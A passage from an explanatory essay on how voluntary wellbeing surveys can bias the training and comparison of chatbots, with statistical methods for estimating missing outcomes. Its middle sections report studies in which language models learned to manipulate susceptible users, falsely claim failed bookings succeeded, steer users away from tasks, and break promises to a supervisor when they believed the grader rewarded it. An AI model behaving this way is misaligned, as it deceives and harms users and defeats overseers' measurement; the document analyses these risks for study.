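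| Data | Two averages, which may be noisy | Enough answers to link kinds of replies with later scores and silence | Little survey data, but knowledge of the scoring rule |
| Credit reaching back over weeks | Not needed, because each model gets one overall score | Needed, to connect replies with a survey a month later | Not needed if the model can predict how users will react |

### Choosing the wrong model from a short test

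A company can pick a worse system even when it has complete data on everyone in its test. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a mathematical model of a service that people join and leave. In each period, a user leaves for good with probability

(1 − q) × (1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations that user gets, and e stands for personal traits the company can't see. The company can tell two segments of users apart. Its old algorithm gives one segment a quality of 0.75 and the other 0.25. Half of all new users belong to each segment, but the well-served ones stay longer and eventually make up three-quarters of the total.

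Ma then simulates a new algorithm that raises the lower quality to about 0.44 and reduces the higher one to about 0.70. Ma's formulas give these results, with the number of users measured in multiples of the arrivals per period:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm in a one-period test | New algorithm in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
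| Number of users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |

The new algorithm does better than the old one on both quality and departures in the test, but eventually does worse on both. The test uses the mix of users that built up under the old algorithm. Quality improves a lot for the poorly served segment, which responds quickly, but falls slightly for the loyal segment, whose numbers take many periods to drop. In the simulation, the total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

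A four-week wellbeing comparison could go wrong in the same way, because it covers the users the previous model attracted and kept. Getting everyone to answer the survey wouldn't fix that. Ma's result is purely theoretical, though, and it applies to mature services that people can freely leave. Its measure of success is also the number of users, who may not be better off for staying.

### Institutions that count only the people who stay

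English therapy services have for years followed a rule that leaves early dropouts out of their results. The national program, whose pilot in Doncaster and Newham kept such complete session scores, counts treatment as completed after two sessions and calculates its recovery rate only from completed courses. Of the 1.38 million referrals that ended in 2017–18, about 40% led to a completed course, 29% ended before the service saw the patient, and another 29% ended after a single appointment (Moller, Ryans and colleagues, 2019, *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report*).

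The official recovery rate that year was 50.8%, but it left out the 395,000 people who had one appointment, and including them could lower it substantially. If they had been as likely to be ill at the start as the other patients, and none of them had recovered, the rate among everyone treated would have been about 30%. That is surely too low, since many of Doncaster's one-visit patients had ended treatment by agreement.

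In 2023, PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reported that therapists had accused NHS England of presenting misleading figures. The recovery rate for NHS England's therapy program in 2021–22 was 50.2%, just above its 50% target. Patients waited an average of 21 days for their first treatment session, then another 50 days for the second. The recovery rate excluded anyone who gave up between the two sessions. Elizabeth Cotton, a researcher and psychotherapist, called the gap between referrals and completed courses "the worst kept secret" in the program.

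An NHS spokesperson replied that routinely collecting outcomes is a key characteristic of the program. The NHS also said that most people who don't complete treatment have more serious mental health problems than the service is designed for. That may explain why they leave, but it supports the critics' point about the arithmetic, because excluding people with more serious problems probably raises the recovery rate. The rule has a practical justification, since measuring improvement takes at least two sets of scores. Neither source shows that a service drove patients away to improve its figures, so this is evidence of an incentive and accidental selection, not of deliberate exclusion.

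Schools provide stronger evidence that people act on such incentives. David Figlio's 2006 paper *Testing, Crime and Punishment* examined more than 40,000 incidents in Florida in which schools suspended two pupils. Schools generally punished low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones, and the gap widened around high-stakes tests, but only in the tested grades. Figlio concluded that schools were using suspensions to change who sat the tests. School staff knew the scoring rule and could directly prevent a pupil from attending, whereas a chatbot has much less control over whether someone opens a survey email.

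### Learning to avoid bad scores

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a learning program would exploit changes it caused in its own user population. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive "present" if acting on it would raise the score, "revealed" if the learning algorithm could discover it with enough training, and "pursued" if the program acts on it. A chatbot trained on respondents' scores could therefore have an incentive to silence people but never discover it.

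In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point on that turn but raised it by a full point on the next. The researchers set agents to maximize only the current turn's reward, so the agents should have defected, and those trained in the ordinary way almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that had cooperated on earlier turns were receiving the delayed points, so they scored well and the procedure copied them.

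A developer who builds each release on whichever recent version scored best does something similar. The developer attributes a month of consequences to the whole model, so nobody has to trace a survey answer to a particular reply. Repeating this selection could accidentally produce a chatbot with well-developed habits of avoiding bad survey answers.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users came back more often when the articles they saw interested them. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so it occurred with ordinary training too, but population-based training sped it up. It did so only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the effect. To counter the effect, the team rotated learners among separate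 copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Language models can learn much more targeted behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In each round they generated thousands of conversations, then trained the model with the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. In a therapy setting, some simulated users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs, and the model learned to do this within a few rounds.

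When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change. In a blog post with the same title, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of susceptible users in the data matters more than their share. If a large product surveyed a million users, a 2% minority would be 20,000 people, and if a fifth of them answered, the developer would still have 4,000 scores from them to train on.

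Another of their settings comes closest to avoidance. The chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the simulated users tended to give bad ratings if it admitted this. It learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who gives up on a trip never discovers that the tool is broken, so the chatbot had learned to prevent the event that led to bad ratings. However, the users still rated every conversation, so the experiment didn't test silence.

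Training on real users' heart reactions taught the Meta AI chatbot to say goodbye and also affected how it handled distress. In a sample conversation that Han and colleagues published, a user says the day is going badly. Their reward model gave a higher score to the reply that offered a list of resources instead of closing with the question "What's on your mind?" They attribute the higher score partly to the missing question. Ending the exchange that way might be harmless, but a distressed user may take it as a cue to leave.

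Nie and colleagues decided against training their social chatbots directly on predictions of user signals such as the thumbs-up after an experiment failed. People often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then reacted to the final answer, so the reward model favored long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. A model fitted to follow-up surveys could learn a similar shortcut if mainly satisfied users responded after conversations on certain subjects.

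### Reasoning about how the reward works

A model that understood the scoring rule wouldn't need thousands of surveys to learn that users' silence can raise its score. Using that knowledge to score higher would require some reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency and defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its output.

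The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish without using it.

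| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. A shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that reward hacks might skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about its score, which corresponds to learned avoidance. A reward-seeker adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader wants, and it can behave well as long as good behavior earns the reward.

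The results show that training can give a model the disposition needed for deliberate avoidance, and that a model can learn a scoring rule from documents. It might learn a wellbeing reward the same way, from the developer's published description. Noisy surveys would offer little protection, because the model could acquire the disposition from coding tasks with immediate grades. But Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model may reason about graders in coding tasks and rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. They didn't test conversations with users or delayed surveys. To avoid bad answers deliberately, a model would also have to predict which reply would make a particular person ignore a survey email a month later.

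### When hidden rewards still count

In reinforcement learning, a monitored Markov decision process formally models an agent that can influence whether it sees its rewards. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each action affects the next situation and the reward. The monitored version adds a separate process, the monitor, which shows the agent either its true reward or nothing.

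*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with an agent in a corridor. A small coin lies near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has pressed a button, and it loses points for pressing it. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, because the coin counts whether or not the agent sees its value.

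An agent gains nothing by hiding a bad reward if its objective counts rewards whether or not they are observed. If the objective is instead the mean over survey respondents, a bad outcome that goes unreported isn't counted. A developer who wants the first kind of objective still has to give the model some way to learn about rewards that are never observed.

Optimistic algorithms such as UCB, which favor uncertain options, can fail in the corridor. The agent keeps taking the nearby small coin without pressing the button, so it never sees the coin's value and never corrects its overestimate. A chatbot trained with such an algorithm could settle on a style of advice that users never report back on.

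*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pessimism for rewards the agent has never seen. In its example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts, it assumes the worst about going left and takes the gold. Pessimism could also discourage the agent from trying options whose rewards are hard but possible to observe, so the algorithm spends part of its time trying to observe those rewards.

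For a chatbot, this pessimism would act much like a fixed penalty for silence. If people in a suicidal crisis never answered the survey, training would favor turning them away, even if talking to the chatbot helped them. The algorithm also stops being pessimistic about a situation once it receives one reward there, so after a single answer from someone in crisis, it would estimate the value of such conversations from whatever answers came in. If those answers came mostly from people who had recovered, the estimate would again be too high.

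### Reasons to doubt it would happen

The delayed survey signal may be too weak for a policy to learn to discourage badly-off users from responding. Halving the response rate of Model B's badly-off users raised its respondent mean by 2.3 points, and a comparison with about 850 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. But if their response rate fell only from 20% to 19%, the mean would rise by 0.22 points, and the developer would need about 116,000 users per version for the same chance of detecting it. Training on individual conversations is harder still, because any of many replies could have led a user not to respond.

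The simulations by Williams and colleagues offer some support for this doubt. They tried optimizing over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Their result is some evidence that learned avoidance would be difficult with the methods of 2024, but it provides little evidence about selection between whole models.

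Companies also have a strong reason to notice when users leave, because losing them costs money. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated a news service in which dissatisfied users could leave, and the recommender lost one point when they did. An agent rewarded for any click lost 15% of its users. One rewarded only for clicks on politically extreme articles lost 18%, and one rewarded only for clicks on moderate articles lost 23%. Manipulating users took time, and some got bored and left in the meantime.

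But the losses were uneven. The agent that promoted extreme articles lost nearly half of the users in the political center, who were the hardest to push to either extreme. A modest overall loss can therefore hide a large one in the group that contributes least to the reward. Revenue also offers no protection when someone ignores the survey but keeps paying for the product. Ma's simulation shows that a change can reduce departures at first and drive users away only later.

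Accidental selection is the most plausible of the three, because it requires only that candidate models differ in which users answer the survey and that the developer compares average scores. Learned avoidance would take far more data, or many rounds of selection. The components of deliberate avoidance exist separately, but nobody appears to have observed a model applying them to a wellbeing survey. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have shown, with real follow-up surveys, a chatbot learning to make unhappy users stop answering. A useful first experiment would repeat the training by Williams and colleagues with simulated users who can ignore the request for a rating.

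## Estimating the outcomes of people who did not answer

The most common methods for estimating an average when some scores are missing assume that the scores are missing at random. Other methods allow the chance of answering to depend on the unseen score, but they need an extra variable with unusual properties. If the variable lacks those properties, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the respondents' uncorrected average.

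### Weighting the answers that arrived

Inverse probability weighting counts each answer in proportion to one divided by its response probability, so that it also stands for similar people who were silent. If there are N users, and p(X) is the probability that a user with recorded information X answers, the estimated mean is

(1/N) × Σ O × R / p(X)

The developer knows whether each user answered, so it can estimate p(X) from complete data, usually with a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no events).

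Suppose the developer can tell from Model B's conversations which users solved the problem they came with, and these are exactly the 700 who fare well. Of those 700 users, 420 (60%) answered the survey, as did 60 (20%) of the other 300. The developer therefore weights each answer from a user who fares well by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each answer from a user who fares badly by 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted answers represent 700 users who fare well and 300 who fare badly, so the estimate is 58, the true mean.

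If the developer knows only that 48% of all users answered, every answer gets the same weight, 1/0.48. Equal weights don't change an average, so the estimate stays at 65. In the earlier example where half the users wanted practical advice and half talked about loneliness, weighting by subject gives 60.9, the same estimate the reward model gave. This corrects only part of the bias, because it can't remove the bias from selection within each subject.

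Weights for repeated surveys grow over time. If people who miss one weekly survey never come back, the probability of answering in week four is the product of four weekly probabilities. If 80% of the remaining users answer each week, that probability is 41%, so each answer in week four gets a weight of 1/0.41, or about 2.4. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* applies this method to a trial with several visits. It uses "stabilized" weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with an estimated probability of being measured at that visit, to make the results less variable.

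Large weights make an estimate less precise, because a few answers can dominate it. A standard approximation for the effective number of answers is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For Model B's 480 answers, this gives 375. If only 2% of its badly-off users answered, the developer would have 426 answers, six of which would each have a weight of 50, and the effective number would be about 62. If one of those six people scored 70 instead of 30, the estimated mean would rise by 2 points.

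Cruder weights sometimes work better for this reason. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, simulated a recommender whose users were less likely to give feedback on items lower down the page. Weights based on the true feedback probabilities removed the bias but made the estimates highly variable. Weights based only on the average feedback rate for each position gave the smallest overall error. When feedback was most selective, this error was 88% lower than with no correction for missing feedback. Despite the paper's title, feedback in the simulation depended on users' recorded traits and not directly on the reward, so the result doesn't show that crude weights would be enough when unhappy people answer less often.

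Weighting can't correct for a group that never answers. If none of Model B's badly-off users responded, the formula would give 49, as though all 300 had scored zero. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, would give 70, as though those users didn't exist. Weighting therefore requires positivity, which means that every kind of user has some chance of answering, and users in a psychiatric ward may have none.

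A developer can also use the weights in training. When training skips users who don't respond, a conversation that leaves someone badly off counts half as much against the model on average if the response rate falls from 20% to 10%. Dividing each conversation's contribution to the update by its response probability makes the average −35 at either rate, so training no longer favors the lower rate. But the developer has to notice that the probability has fallen. With the old weight of 5, the conversation with the 10% response rate would contribute −17.5 on average, and training would favor it again.

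### Filling in the missing scores

An analyst can fill in the missing scores instead of giving some answers more weight. A reward model does this when it scores the conversations of users who did not answer, but it predicts nearly the same score for similar users. Real scores vary more, so treating the predictions as survey answers makes the margin of error too small.

Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing scores at random from a fitted model. For each of the 400 lonely users who didn't answer, the developer would draw a 70 with 60% probability or a 30 with 40% probability, matching the lonely users who did. It would do the same for the other subject, calculate the overall mean, and repeat the whole process, say, 20 times. The final estimate is the average of the 20 means. Its variance (the square of its standard error) is

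W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where M is the number of repetitions, W is the average variance within the completed datasets and B is the variance between their means. A proper version also redraws the 60% and 40% each time, because the developer estimated them from only 100 answers. The result is still about 60.9, with a more honest margin of error.

Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, compare imputation with weighting. Imputation is generally more precise because it uses partial records that weighting discards. But it requires a model of all the missing values together, while weighting requires only a model of who has complete data. When much of the data is missing, mistakes in either model can cause serious bias.

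For some studies, the recommended approach is to combine weighting with imputation. In a cohort of people born in Britain in 1958, 41% missed the visit at age 45. Researchers used weights to allow for the people who didn't come, and imputed scattered gaps in the records of those who did. A developer could similarly impute one skipped question on a PHQ-9 but use weights for people who never opened the survey.

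Doubly robust estimation combines a model of the scores with a model of who answers. If m(X) is the score that the reward model predicts, the estimate is the average over all users of

m(X) + O × (R − m(X)) / p(X)

The calculation starts with a predicted score for every user, then corrects it using the weighted errors among respondents. If the reward model predicts 65 for every Model B user, respondents who fare well score 5 points above the prediction and those who fare badly score 35 below. With the right weights, these errors average −7 across all 1,000 users, so the estimate falls to 58.

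| Predicted scores | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right (70 and 30) | Right (1.67 and 5) | 58 |
| Wrong (65 for everyone) | Right (1.67 and 5) | 58 |
| Right (70 and 30) | Wrong (2.08 for everyone) | 58 |
| Wrong (65 for everyone) | Wrong (2.08 for everyone) | 65 |

The estimate is correct if either model is right, and it can be more precise than plain weighting. *Missing data approaches for probability regression models with missing outcomes with applications* (Qi and Sun, 2014) shows that this gain in precision is larger when the predictions use all the recorded variables.

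The name "doubly robust" can make the method sound safer than it is, though. Both models rely on the same recorded information, so both will be wrong if people didn't answer because of a low mood that the logs didn't capture. When the models use only the subject of the conversation, the doubly robust estimate for Model B is 60.9, like the other estimates.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 for cases where unseen causes affect both the outcome and whether anyone observes it. It has two equations, one for the score and one for answering:

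R = a + bX + u

O = 1 if c + dX + eZ + v > 0

Here a to e are numbers to estimate, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded that affects wellbeing and answering, respectively. The model assumes that u and v follow bell curves with some correlation, ρ. If ρ is positive, people who answer more readily than their records suggest also tend to feel better than their records suggest.

Z is what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects whether people answer but does not affect their wellbeing and shares no causes with it.

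Among people who answer, the average of u is ρ times the standard deviation of u times

λ = (height of the bell curve at the cutoff) / (probability of answering)

The What Works Clearinghouse uses this expression to set its attrition thresholds. An analyst first fits the answering equation to all users and calculates λ for each respondent, then adds λ to the equation for the score to account for the effect of selection.

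Suppose a developer sends one invitation to a random half of its users and several reminders to the rest. In the first group, 30% respond, with a mean score of 66, and in the second, 60% respond, with a mean of 63. Under the bell-curve assumption, λ is 1.16 at the lower response rate and 0.64 at the higher one, so the mean falls by 3 points as λ falls by 0.52. If everyone answered, λ would be zero, and extending the same trend to that point gives a mean of about 59.2.

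That last step extrapolates well beyond the data. If the reminders only added respondents, the people they brought in averaged 60, but 40% of users wouldn't have answered in either half. The estimate of 59.2 implies that those users average about 54, a figure that comes entirely from the assumed bell curve. The survey responses would be the same if those users averaged 60, which would make the true mean 61.8, or 40, which would make it 53.8.

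Finding a suitable Z is also hard. Reminders might bring people back to the chatbot and so change their wellbeing. The emails in the Hong Kong trial increased use of the chatbots without clearly reducing attrition, which is the opposite of what the model needs. An analyst can fit the model without any Z, but λ is then nearly a straight-line function of X over much of its range. Only its slight curvature separates selection from the ordinary effects of X, so the result depends even more on the bell-curve assumption.

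Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to Character.AI users. For Z, they used a strong candidate, the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, and left it out of the equations for later outcomes. Their estimates of ρ ranged from 0.29 to 0.37 for three measures of chatbot engagement, which suggests that people who were more likely to return than the equations predicted also tended to be more engaged than predicted. For wellbeing, they added λ to each equation. This works only if the number of completed tasks is unrelated to later wellbeing once the equations account for earlier wellbeing, age and the other recorded traits. That is debatable, since someone who completes hundreds of small paid tasks may be short of money or stuck at home.

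### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is a fully recorded variable that is informative about wellbeing but unrelated to whether someone answers, once wellbeing and the other recorded information are known. These properties are nearly the opposite of those of Heckman's Z. Mahrooghi and colleagues needed a variable of this kind for their bandit method. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, give the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, perhaps because of what they thought of the child, but the researchers had a parent's report for every child. A parent's opinion probably agrees with the teacher's to some extent, but it is unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given view of the child fills in the form.

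Without such a variable, even strong assumptions about the shape of the data may not be enough to determine the true mean. Miao and colleagues point out that if scores follow a bell curve and the chance of answering follows a standard S-shaped function of the score, different true means can still produce the same observed data.

For a chatbot, the shadow variable might be whether a user comes back to the app the following month. The logs show this for everyone. Among Model B's respondents, suppose 336 of the 420 who fare well come back (80%), and 24 of the 60 who fare badly (40%). If silent users behave like respondents with the same wellbeing, those two rates apply to everybody. The logs show that 680 of all 1,000 users came back, so the share s who fare well must satisfy

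0.80 × s + 0.40 × (1 − s) = 0.68

The solution is s = 0.70, so 70% of users score 70, 30% score 30, and the mean is 58. The developer recovers the true value even though answering depends directly on wellbeing and nothing in the logs separates the two groups.

The result is sensitive to errors because solving for s means dividing by the gap between the two return rates. An error of one percentage point in the overall return rate changes the estimated mean by 1 point if the gap is 40 percentage points, and by 4 points if the gap is 10. The 40% figure comes from only 60 people, and chance variation in that figure alone could move the estimate by almost 4 points in either direction.

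A yes-or-no shadow variable works only for an outcome with two levels, so a score from 0 to 100 needs a shadow variable with more possible values, such as the number of days a person used the app. According to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015), a continuous outcome requires at least one continuous shadow variable, along with further conditions.

The most serious problem is that returning and answering may have a common cause. Someone who has deleted the app won't come back to it and won't see a survey inside it, however they feel. Respondents will then return more often than silent users with the same wellbeing:

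| Return rate | Respondents | Silent users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faring well, no common cause | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Faring badly, no common cause | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Faring well, with churn | 85% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Faring badly, with churn | 60% | 35% | 40% |

In both versions, 68% of all users come back and the true mean is 58. But in the version with churn, the developer applies the return rates observed among respondents, 85% and 60%, to everyone. The same calculation then gives s = 0.32 and a mean of 42.8, which is 15.2 points too low. The uncorrected respondent mean was only 7 points too high.

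The developer can sometimes detect the failure from the result. If 70% of the badly-off respondents came back, for instance, the equation would give a negative share of users faring well, which is impossible. But 32% is believable, and the developer could not tell from these data that it was wrong.

A wellbeing score from sign-up is another candidate shadow variable, since everyone completed it before any churn. It would qualify if people's decision to answer depended on how they feel now and not on how they felt at sign-up. But a user who has fallen from 70 to 40 may blame the chatbot and ignore its survey, while one who has risen from 20 to 40 may be grateful and answer. If so, the sign-up score affects answering even among people with the same current wellbeing, and it isn't a valid shadow variable.

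### Judging a policy from logged data

Off-policy evaluation lets a developer estimate how a new policy would perform before releasing it, using records collected under an older policy. Two recent papers use shadow variables to extend this method to rewards that are missing not at random.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers dropout after which no further rewards or situations are recorded for a person. The paper proves that standard methods remain valid if dropout depends only on recorded information. The respondent mean can still be biased in that case, but the standard methods avoid this bias because they estimate values separately for each situation and then average over a chosen mix of starting situations. If dropout depends on the unseen outcome, these methods can be biased too.

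Their solution is to weight each observed step by one divided by the probability of staying. That probability depends on outcomes that are missing for everyone who left, so an ordinary logistic regression can't estimate it. Instead, they look for weights that make the people who stayed match the full group on recorded variables, including the shadow variable. In the example without churn, the weights for Model B's respondents would have to reproduce both the 1,000 users and the 680 who came back:

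420 × w₁ + 60 × w₂ = 1,000

336 × w₁ + 24 × w₂ = 680

The solution is w₁ = 1.67 and w₂ = 5, the correct weights for users who fare well and badly.

Wang and colleagues' method requires a valid shadow variable at every step, a correct form for the dropout model, and some minimum chance of staying in every situation. In practice, they set a floor of 1% on the estimated probability of staying, so that no record could count more than 100 times.

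The method was tested in simulations where people with higher rewards were more likely to leave. With 1,000 people followed for 10 steps, ignoring dropout gave an average error of −0.61, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. Weighting reduced the error to about −0.02, and the intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. With 25 steps, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

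Wang and colleagues then used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 72% had incomplete records for the 48-hour study period, mostly because they had left intensive care early. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. Correcting for dropout barely changed the results, and nobody knows the true values. To compare the estimates with known values, the researchers deleted parts of 4,490 complete records according to a rule they had written. Estimates that ignored the deletions were 0.57 to 0.72 too low for four treatment policies, whose values ranged from 1.1 to 2.4. The weighted estimates were within 0.09 of the values from complete data, though their standard errors were 0.5 or more.

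The uncorrected estimates nevertheless ranked the four policies in the right order, because they were all too low by similar amounts. A developer comparing chatbots couldn't rely on the errors being similar, since two chatbots may lose different kinds of users. The deletion rule also used the patient's next consciousness score but not the previous one, so the shadow variable was valid by design.

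*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) addresses a different pattern, in which the reward is missing but the next state is still recorded. In one example, a patient whose symptoms are getting worse skips a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the hospital still records the next laboratory results. The method uses this next state as the shadow variable, so the analyst doesn't have to find another.

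Their method relies on a bridge function, which gives each possible next state a number. The numbers have to average out to the true reward among people who have that reward. With return visits as the next state, the two numbers for Model B must satisfy

0.80 × b(returned) + 0.20 × b(left) = 70

0.40 × b(returned) + 0.60 × b(left) = 30

The solution is 90 for a user who returned and −10 for one who left. Since 68% of users returned, the mean is 0.68 × 90 + 0.32 × (−10) = 58. The two values aren't sensible guesses about any individual, and −10 is outside the scale. Wei and colleagues keep the observed rewards and use the bridge function only for the missing ones, which gives the same mean here. They don't need to estimate response probabilities, so they avoid very large weights.

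The assumptions are still demanding. The analyst must have the next state for everyone. Among people with the same current state, action and reward, the next state must be unrelated to whether the reward was recorded. Every combination of state, action and reward must have some chance of being observed. The next state must also be detailed enough to distinguish the possible rewards, a condition called completeness.

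Wei and colleagues tested the method on 13,943 sepsis patients, using improvement in an organ failure score as the reward. They started with complete rewards and hid some, mostly low ones. The table shows the estimated value of one treatment policy. The estimate from complete rewards differs between columns because the policy treats patients more cautiously when their last result is missing.

| Share of rewards hidden | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
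|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rewards, for reference | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Bridge function | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Weighting | 4.15 | 5.58 | 7.10 | 11.91 |
| Ignore missing rewards | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Ordinary imputation | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

The bridge function was the most accurate method at every level of missing data, and was almost exact with 20% of the rewards hidden. With 80% hidden, its estimate was more than twice the reference value, and a voluntary survey of chatbot users could easily have that much missing data. Ordinary imputation was worse than ignoring the missing rewards, because it filled each gap using patients whose rewards were visible, and the errors accumulated over ten steps. The weighting method did poorly, but it was adapted from a method that Wang and colleagues designed for people who leave altogether, so this result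 doesn't show that the original method fails in that situation.

### Users who have left

The approach of Wei and colleagues is fairly well suited to users who ignore the survey but keep chatting. These users' later conversations could serve as the next state, and may contain more information about wellbeing than a return visit alone. But people who like the chatbot may both chat more and answer more surveys, whatever their wellbeing. Wei and colleagues caution that such unrecorded influences can bias their estimates.

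The method suits churned users much less well, because they have no later conversations. The developer could record "left" as their next state, but users who have left can't answer an in-app survey. This breaks the assumption that the next state is unrelated to whether the reward was observed, which is why the return-visit estimate fell to 42.8. Churned users could answer an emailed survey, but people who have given up on a product are probably less willing to open its emails, even when they feel as well as those who stayed.

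The method of Wang and colleagues is meant for records that end, and it estimates a policy's value as if nobody had dropped out. That makes sense for a patient whose data stop at discharge. For a chatbot, it would mean estimating how people would have fared if they had kept using it, but the developer needs to know how they fared after leaving. The method also requires some chance of staying in every situation, and this condition isn't met if everyone who has a sufficiently bad experience leaves.

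Training a policy on these estimates also risks rewarding retention again. With the bridge values from the example, a silent user who returns counts as 90 and one who doesn't counts as −10, so the policy would gain 100 points for every silent user it brought back, even if the user felt no better. Return visits helped predict wellbeing under the old policy, but a policy that learned to increase them directly would weaken that connection.

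## Bounds and sensitivity tests when the missing outcomes stay unknown

If a developer has no valid shadow variable and doubts that scores are missing at random, the answers can't determine the true average. The developer can still calculate the range of averages consistent with the answers, or work out how badly the users who didn't answer would have to be faring to change which model looks better.

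### Filling every gap with the worst and best score

Worst-case bounds come from giving every silent user the lowest score on the scale, then repeating the calculation with the highest. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed them for randomized experiments with missing data. If a share P of users answer, and their scores average m on a scale from 0 to 100, the true mean lies between

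P × m  and  P × m + (1 − P) × 100

For Model A, 58% of users answered and their average score was 63.1, so the true mean for all users is between 36.6 and 78.6. For Model B, it is between 31.2 and 83.2. Model A's true mean could therefore be anywhere from 46.6 points below Model B's to 47.4 points above it, so we can't rank the two models from the answers alone.

The width of the worst-case range is the share of scores that are missing times the length of the scale, so surveying more users at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. Only 37% of the Character.AI users studied by Zhang and colleagues answered again a year later, so worst-case bounds on the whole group's average wellbeing would span 63% of the scale. Even if not answering were unrelated to wellbeing, more than 96% of each model's users would have to answer before the bounds could show that model A was better.

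Assumptions about the silent users narrow the range:

| Assumption about silent users' average | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 36.6 to 78.6 | 31.2 to 83.2 | −46.6 to +47.4 |
| No higher than respondents' average | 36.6 to 63.1 | 31.2 to 65.0 | −28.4 to +31.9 |
| Between 30 and 70 | 49.2 to 66.0 | 46.8 to 67.6 | −18.4 to +19.2 |
| Between 30 and respondents' average | 49.2 to 63.1 | 46.8 to 65.0 | −15.8 to +16.3 |

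None of these assumptions is enough to rank the models. The assumption that silent users fare no better than respondents is also doubtful, because some people leave once they have solved their problem.

Bounds are more useful when less data is missing. In *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) work through an invented study in which a treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome by 17 percentage points and about 21% of outcomes are missing. The worst-case range for the effect is −7 to 35 points. They then assume that at most 80% of the missing people left for reasons related to the outcome, and that those people's risk was between a third and three times that of similar people who stayed. These assumptions narrow the range to 6 to 26 points, which is enough to conclude that the treatment does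 harm. A developer could justify the 80% figure if, for example, delivery records showed that a fifth of the missing answers came from emails that bounced for technical reasons.

### Trimming the extra answers

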